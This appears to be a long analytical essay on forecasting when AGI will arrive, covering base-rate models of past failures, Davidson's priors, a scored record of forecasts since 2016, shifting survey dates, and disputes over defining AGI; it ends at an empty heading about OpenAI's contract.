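| Chance in the first year | Ten-year chance at the start | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
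|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.93% |

Past failures should make someone who expected AGI almost at once much less hopeful, but they should barely change the view of someone who always thought it would take centuries. In this model, a person who now puts the ten-year chance below 1% can't justify that by pointing to seventy years of failure, and must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start.

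The formula also uses years rather than predictions. Whether one person or six hundred wrongly predicted AGI for 1990, we learned only that AGI did not arrive that year. Additional failed predictions therefore do not make AGI less likely.

Under the model, always predicting that machine intelligence is twenty years away isn't irrational in itself. The wait that gives a 50% chance of success is *N* − 1 + *n* years, so it grows by a year with every failure. A forecaster who started at 1 in 100 would have expected to wait 99 years in 1956 and should expect to wait 169 years now. Someone who knew only that the attempts had failed should therefore push the date back even faster than someone who always says twenty years. AI Impacts also points out that some reasonable forecasts give the same wait as time passes, so an unchanging wait is only modest evidence that forecasters ignore what happens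 around them.

### Counting computing power instead

Davidson (2021) based *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, on this model. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI hadn't arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person for no more money, which is close to HLMI.

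The traditional starting point is a rule that the mathematician Laplace used to work out how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is more than even Simon claimed. And although nothing about the world has changed, the 91% becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year.

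Davidson therefore looked for a more sensible first-year chance, using four comparisons:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious field of science set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures missing from such a list. His estimates range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300, with a floor of 1 in 3,000.
- Other technologies that scientists are trying to build now. If each had a high chance, the world should expect several revolutions a decade, so he caps the chance at 1 in 100 or even 1 in 300.
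- Inventions that transformed work and society. There have been about two, which suggests less than 1 in 130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have settled at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

He calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. The best guess gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 9%. The comparisons are the weakest part of the report. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a conjecture than a machine, or like neither, can choose a different number and get a different probability.

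The choice of trial matters nearly as much. Counting calendar years gives 1957, when a handful of people shared a few slow machines, the same weight as 2020. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. The field has recently grown faster than research in general, so each year contains more of these trials, and his best guess for 2036 rises to 8%.

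He then counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such steps. Under his assumptions, which start with a dollar's worth of computing in 1956, there were nearly 18 tenfold increases up to 2020. He expected at least three more by 2036 if the most expensive training run then cost $100 million, and about six if it cost $100 billion. Averaging the two cases gave him about 10%.

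He raised this to 15% mainly by giving half the weight to a later starting date. If nobody could have built AGI until computers were powerful enough to run something like a human brain for two weeks, the failures before then don't count. This is the most important objection to the argument from past failures, but its effect in the model depends on the assumed chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. If it is 1 in 300, the probability rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

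If trials are counted by computing power, however, a rapid rise in spending brings more failures as well as more chances of success, because each trial that passes without AGI is a failure. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so OpenAI had reached Davidson's cautious figure for 2036 some 13 years early. A forecaster who counts this way must accept that many of the trials Davidson expected by 2036 have already taken place without producing AGI by his definition.

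Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, after combining all his versions and giving some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He thinks the failure to build it so far is "not strong evidence" for a low probability.

An obvious objection is that the odds of success in research change from year to year. Nobody could have stumbled on AGI in 1957, because too many pieces were missing. Davidson tried versions of his model in which researchers have to solve several separate problems. In these versions, the chance of finishing starts near zero and climbs for decades, and early failures count for less because everyone should have expected them. When he kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred. The objection is fair, and it slightly weakens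 the argument from past failures.

A more serious limit is that the model ignores all evidence about the machines themselves. Davidson himself thought in 2021 that it gave too high a chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near it. The same omission could now make the estimate too low, since a person who emerged from isolation in 2026 knowing only the number of failures would not know that computers could hold a conversation.

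### How far the argument goes

Past failures do show that forecasters' confidence is weak evidence. If people announce in every decade that AGI is near, they are about as likely to say so when it is far off as when it is close. The likelihood ratio of their announcement is then near 1, so it leaves the probability that AGI is near at about its base rate. A smoke alarm that goes off every morning is useless, but it doesn't make a fire any less likely. The argument's conclusion, that present predictions will probably fail, is therefore reasonable for anyone who has no other evidence, but because the base rate is low, not because earlier forecasters were wrong.

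The base rate also shows how much other evidence a forecaster needs. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI within Brockman's "next couple of years" is 2/171, or 1.2%, after seventy failures. To raise it to 50%, he would need evidence about 85 times as likely if AGI arrives within those two years as if it doesn't. For a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, the ratio would be about 17.

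Those figures are hard to meet, but the seventy failures account for less than half of each. Without them, Brockman would still need a ratio of about 50 for two years and about 10 for ten years. Most of each figure comes from the judgement that such a machine was always going to be hard to build, which people could already have made in 1956.

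## How forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

Anyone who gives AGI much better odds than the base rate needs evidence, such as a record of being right about smaller things. Enough forecasts have come due since 2016 for track records to exist. Some of these forecasts are dates that well-known people volunteered, and others come from groups who answered the same questions under fixed rules.

AI Impacts began surveying AI researchers in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hired professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). He graded the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*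 covers a 2022 contest with 169 participants, some experts and others "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its followers for predictions about 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's answers with what happened.

A forecast errs early if the event happens later than predicted, or if no system reaches the predicted score. It errs late if the event happens sooner than predicted, or if a system beats the predicted score.

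| Who and when | Forecast | Test | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Even odds that AI can write a good high-school essay by 2026 | High marks in a history class, and no plagiarism | Language models could do it by about 2023 | Late |
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | None stated | Hospitals still need radiologists | Early |
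| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | None stated | Not by July 2025 | Early |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH | Best score by June 30, 2022 | 50.3% | Late |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU | Best score by June 30, 2022 | 68% | Late |
| Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10 | Best score by June 30, 2022 | Somewhat lower | Early |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Games against people | Late 2022 | Late |
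| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A rise in AI-written propaganda | None stated | Had not come by 2025 | Early |
| "Vitor", a blog reader, 2022 | No image program can compose complicated scenes by June 2025 | Three of five set scenes, ten tries each | GPT-4o did it in spring 2025 | Late |
| Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | A gold-medal score | July 2025 | Late |
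| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | None stated | Not in 2025 | Early |
| AI Digest survey | 62% on Cybench | Best score by end of 2025 | 82% | Late |
| AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | Best score by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Early |
| AI Digest survey | $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | Annualised revenue at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Late |
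| AI Digest survey | 2% of Americans call computers and technology the country's top problem | Opinion polls to end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | None stated | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Early |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Best score by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Early |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | Best score in 2026 | 33% | Late |

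### Dates that came too soon

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. The ten years run out in late 2026. Programs now match radiologists at some narrow jobs, such as spotting a tumour on a mammogram, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and advise other doctors. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but following his advice would have left hospitals short of doctors they still needed.

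Musk named no test on either occasion, so his forecasts are hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions* rates his 2024 claim "mostly false" and notes that the unevenness of AI's abilities complicates the verdict. He did keep to roughly the same date from 2020 to 2024, and didn't push it back until 2025. The same list includes Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. None of the models solved one, but a single miss at 60% counts for little against him. Victor Taelin took a greater risk by offering to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, so the failure was easy to see.

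Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was wrong about the industry as a whole, since Google and Microsoft put their own shares at roughly 30% that spring. His own company, Anthropic, is the most favourable place to test the claim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. If "over 80%" means less than 90%, Amodei's forecast was at least eight months too early even for Anthropic. But Anthropic puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits, and a forecast that AI would write a tenth of the company's code in 2026 would have been much further off than his.

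### Marking "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each quantity they had predicted, they compared how fast it had moved with the pace in the scenario. They found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised that figure upwards.

The figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how they averaged the predictions. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they thought would then count for too much. Their reason is sensible, but the difference between these results makes the 65% less exact than it sounds.

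OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The forecasters had also published a graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete, but it contained an error that skewed one comparison. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace in that graph but 1.04 of the pace in a corrected version.

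The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their forecast had therefore started from a wrong estimate. The AI Digest survey had a smaller version of the same problem, because it gave people a starting figure for revenue that was several months old.

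If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff, this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. By early 2026, he expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

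People tend to grade their own forecasts generously, as Kurzweil did. These forecasters published their numbers in a spreadsheet and graded several of them poorly. Their verdict that most of the story's descriptions were "on pace" deserves less weight than their grades for the numbers, because phrases such as "struggle to get widespread usage" leave a lot of room for interpretation.

### Scores that came sooner than expected

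The largest miss among the group forecasts was on MATH, a set of competition problems. When Steinhardt's group released the test, somebody told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond anything AI could do. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025, a forecast Steinhardt thought surprisingly bold. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

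Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing was bad luck, but it only partly excuses them, because 50% was in the far tail of the range they had given. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. To check whether this mattered, Steinhardt looked at a forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that did not have this limit. Even for 2026, Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

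The same forecasters also predicted scores that were too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level, and slightly too low on a test of recognising actions in videos. They predicted too high a score on adversarial CIFAR-10, which uses pictures altered slightly to make the program misclassify them. People who retell the MATH forecast usually leave out this overestimate.

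Some forecasters adjusted after one bad year. Steinhardt entered the 2023 round himself, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his middle estimate, while the MMLU result was slightly above his middle estimate for that test. Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters were fairly close on MATH but far too low on MMLU for the second year running, although Steinhardt had publicly told them in advance that their MMLU forecast was too low.

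*What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered weapons and energy as well as AI, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks this was because they hadn't noticed Minerva, which had just come out. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they knew about recent developments.

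Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and a single miss like that could be bad luck. That explanation is less likely when the same forecasters were also too low on other AI questions. But these misses aren't fully independent, because one advance in language models raised all the scores together.

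Results on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, suggest that experts still underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, had a median forecast of 14% for 2026, and the best score has been more than twice that.

Some sceptics have made the same mistake. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Lex Fridman that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but he would then need another way to test for it.

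Vitor's forecast came much closer. In June 2022 he bet the blogger Scott Alexander that image programs would still fail three years later on scenes such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but his readers persuaded him that he hadn't won. The program that settled the bet arrived only a few months before the deadline, so Vitor lost but was roughly right about the pace. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten feats on his list by the end of 2025, and by his own count the prediction held.

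### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest survey is the best test of whether forecasters have improved, because its questions were fixed in advance and covered more than test scores. Its respondents weren't typical. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

The forecasters' median prediction was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, they predicted 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning on which a human expert scores 1, they predicted 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Their predictions were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

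The forecasters' success on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, against a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score, a year before the deadline, was already above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. Later forecasts were much higher and raised the overall median. The final figure therefore makes the group appear to have foreseen an advance that most early respondents missed.

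Like "AI 2027", they were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a program can fix real bugs in open-source software. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the error. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score 84%, below both forecasts. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation because models had between them solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have remembered answers that the faulty tests would accept.

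People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting the next year's scores. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predicting those scores correctly is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for AGI. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and disagree completely about what office work a machine with those scores could do.

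### Test scores and effects on work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, forecasts about tests should err late, or at least not early, and forecasts about work should err early. At first sight the record fits. Of the 11 forecasts in the table that are about a set test, eight erred late. Of the five about effects on the world, four erred early, with revenue as the exception. (Musk's two belong in neither group, since he was talking about intelligence in general.)

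Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", also partly fits the pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. AI beat people at Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, while the propaganda he predicted didn't appear. But one clear effect on the world, the American government's decision to control chip exports to China, also came sooner than he expected, in late 2022 rather than mid-2024.

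These examples could show such a pattern even if forecasters had no such tendency. One reason is that a forecast can't be shown to be too late until the event happens. Radiologists haven't been replaced, so, as with AGI, every forecast date that has passed was too early. A forecast of 2050 may turn out to be far too late, but it can't be counted as an error yet. When AI has already passed a test, people can check every forecast of when it would, including those that were too late.

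The starting score also affects whether forecasts turn out too high or too low. When the best system scores 7%, as on MATH, a forecast can be too low by 90 points, but it can be far too high only if it predicts a large leap. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was already about 72%, and both median forecasts were too high. New tests, where scores begin near zero, attract the most forecasts. Researchers also lose interest in tests on which nobody makes progress, and forecasts of high scores would have failed on those tests.

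Fame also affects which forecasts are compared here. The test forecasts mostly come from panelists who were asked for them, while the forecasts about work come from Hinton and Amodei, who volunteered theirs and whom journalists quoted for years because they were wrong. Few people remember the executive who said in 2016 that radiologists would be fine, because a modest forecast about jobs that came true doesn't make a good story.

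The AI Digest survey avoids most of these problems because the same people answered every question at the same time, and it gives Patel's idea little support. The forecasters were close on some scores, low on others and high on one. Only the revenue question bore on whether customers found AI useful, and their forecasts for it were too low by almost half. Epoch thinks the results largely support Patel and treats revenue as a possible counterexample. But revenue is the survey's strongest evidence on his point about usefulness, and it goes against him. It isn't a perfect measure, because companies can pay for software that turns out not to help them.

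The results for "AI 2027" only partly match what Patel would expect. It overestimated how much AI helps researchers, as he would expect, but it slightly underestimated revenue and overestimated coding scores, which is the opposite of what he would expect. A trial by the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI made them twice as fast at coding, but that would speed up their research by much less, because experiments have to wait for computers. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* objected that software engineering involves far more than the separate tasks in benchmarks. If the pattern is real, this is the best explanation for it.

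Very few forecasts about work can be scored. One that can is from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. The public's median forecast is 10%.

### How the expected dates have moved

None of the dates that surveys have forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived, so nobody can check them, but the forecasts have changed a lot. AI Impacts sends its survey invitations to researchers who have published at leading conferences and journals.

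| Survey | Invited | Replied | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (about 14%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last round only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the figures. They come from the 1,580 people left after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. All of them answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

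The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the forecast date had stayed at 2061, the wait would have fallen only to 37 years by 2024, so the passing of time explains less than a third of the fall. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. But AI Impacts also drew respondents from six publication venues in 2023, up from two conferences, so some of the change may come from asking different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

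A group that uses evidence well can't predict whether its next forecast will be earlier or later, because if it could, it would have changed its forecast already. Three moves in a row toward earlier dates might therefore mean that researchers keep reacting too little to new evidence, in which case we might expect the next survey to give an earlier date again. But three moves would also all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

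The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than eight years of progress has. AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every task (HLMI) and others when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the latest survey gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years, while the HLMI date has moved by only 19 years since 2016. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore accurately quote very different dates from the same survey. AI Impacts also asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second version tends to produce later dates.

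Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves to get the published date, so it is not the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2045 and the other half gave 10%. The average would be 50%, so the published date would be 2045, although no respondent thought the chances were even.

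Nine in ten people invited to the latest survey didn't reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who declined for that reason expect HLMI later than those who replied, the published dates are too early. Grace and colleagues found little sign of bias when they compared response rates between groups, but that comparison can't show what the people who didn't reply believe. Researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less and so receive fewer invitations, which makes the published dates later.

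In July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,800 people on Metaculus was that the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes several set tests, would arrive in August 2028. That was later than the median in 2025, although scores on most benchmarks had risen quickly in the meantime. The forecasters may have decided that high scores matter less than they had thought, or they may just have seen another year pass without a system that met every condition. The median for the site's more demanding question about general AI was October 2032.

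The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting when AGI will arrive, and the institute has itself confused the two kinds of forecast. It first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, then corrected this after a critic pointed out that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario. The experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 round that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040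 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that defined AGI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. But 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

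## Predicting something that has no agreed definition

All 103 researchers in the October 2026 poll answered using the same definition of AGI, but they still disagreed about whether existing systems meet it. Some critics argue that claims that AGI is near deserve no weight because the term has no agreed meaning. In their view, nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it true, and we can learn nothing about the future from a claim nobody can check.

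In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the question of whether bigger models will lead to AGI "probably ill-conceived", because he thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI should not be the field's main goal, partly because the familiar word creates an "illusion of consensus". They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as doing many kinds of task, being trainable for any task, or coping with unfamiliar data. A program that can learn any board game, but only one at a time, is general in one of these senses but not in another. Unless researchers say which sense they mean, they can present almost any good result as progress towards AGI, and no bad result counts as evidence against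 that progress.

A prediction about AGI can be wrong even though people don't agree on what AGI means. People also disagree about how much money makes someone rich, but a prediction that a woman will be rich by 2030 is plainly wrong if she is bankrupt that year. The disagreement matters only if some people would call her rich and others wouldn't. Similarly, Brockman's prediction will have failed if AI systems in 2028 still can't do half of what an office worker does on a computer, whichever definition of AGI people prefer.

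The argument also counts against sceptics, because if "AGI" is meaningless, so is "AGI is decades away". Marcus comes close to this problem. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now", and praised AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. But he also insists that AGI hasn't arrived, which makes sense only if the term is clear enough for him to tell.

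Blili-Hamelin and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they argue about what researchers should aim for, not about what will happen. Someone could accept their whole case and still want to know when a machine will be able to do an accountant's job. Their paper is good evidence that the word is vague and that the vagueness does harm, but it doesn't show that every forecast using the word is worthless.

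### The exchange in *Nature*

On February 2, 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, who argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, who described the essay for the university, writes that they require a generally intelligent system to have breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the level needed to pass a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two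 tiers, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or a body. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Their underlying principle is that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says.

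In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus require AGI to be flexible, general and reliable, especially in situations it hasn't met before. They think benchmarks show little about this, because companies train models on the tests or on very similar material. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after small changes to the questions, but kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information, probably because the models hadn't been using it.

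They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but few would credit them with abstract thought. In another experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

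The pigeon argument is weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition is based only on results, so anyone who accepts it can't dismiss a system for getting the right answers in the wrong way. They can still argue that the wrong way will produce wrong answers elsewhere, and the medical studies are the best evidence in the reply because they support that argument.

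The economic evidence is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But productivity also depends on how many firms use a system and how well they use it, so even a generally intelligent system could add little if few firms adopted it. They also complain that others have redefined AGI in economic terms, as the ability to do a large share of useful work. But the earliest known use of the phrase, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, already referred to systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

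Chen and his co-authors have the stronger argument about perfection, since people also make mistakes and misremember things. Their principle works less well for faults that people mostly don't have. They complain that industry leaders demand "instant learning", but a new employee learns a job over several weeks and still knows it the next month. Bostrom's remark about the recruit on a permanent first day describes a machine that can't do this. Another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that minds and language models aren't directly comparable.

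The two sides largely agree about what the models can do. Both accept that the models score highly on hard tests and make strange mistakes, but they still disagree about one factual question, which is how badly the models fail on unfamiliar problems. If Chen and his co-authors are right about what "AGI" means, it has already arrived without ending scarcity or the human race, and people who expected AGI to do either were predicting a different kind of machine.

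### How the definition moves the date

Forecasters can avoid this kind of dispute by fixing a test in advance, and the date they predict then depends on the test they choose. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the criteria for the easier of the site's two questions. The harder question has four different tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a far more demanding standard.

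| What people are forecasting | What the system must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Pass a typed Turing test; score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics; explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| "General" AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound; assemble a model car from instructions; average 90% on MMLU's exam questions; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems | October 2032 |
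| AGI, according to the expert panel | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from asking different people. The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare because they are on the same site and have similar numbers of forecasters. The median forecast for the question with harder tests is about four years later. In June 2026, the range Metaculus showed for the easier question ran from November 2026 to March 2032, and the range for the harder one ran from March 2029 to June 2041. Each range is wider than the gap between the two medians, so the forecasters' uncertainty about when a machine would pass either set of tests was greater than the difference between the sets could explain.

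The experts' 2050 is also less definite than it sounds, because it applies only if most of the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists. They put that at 80%, which makes the overall chance about 40% by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 on the same condition, which works out at 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

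A stated test still leaves room for argument. The easier Metaculus question requires a system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the Turing test as the hardest of the question's four requirements, since it is the only one with an opponent trying to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test against judges who mostly made small talk. If people dispute a result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two versions of its own standard in one article, where a footnote compares the system with the top human performer instead of the 90th percentile.

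The most important word in the panel's definition is "every". A system that beat leading professionals in 499 occupations but failed in the 500th wouldn't count as AGI, although it would already have transformed the economy. The date in the last row is therefore too late for someone deciding when to prepare for large effects on office work.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract

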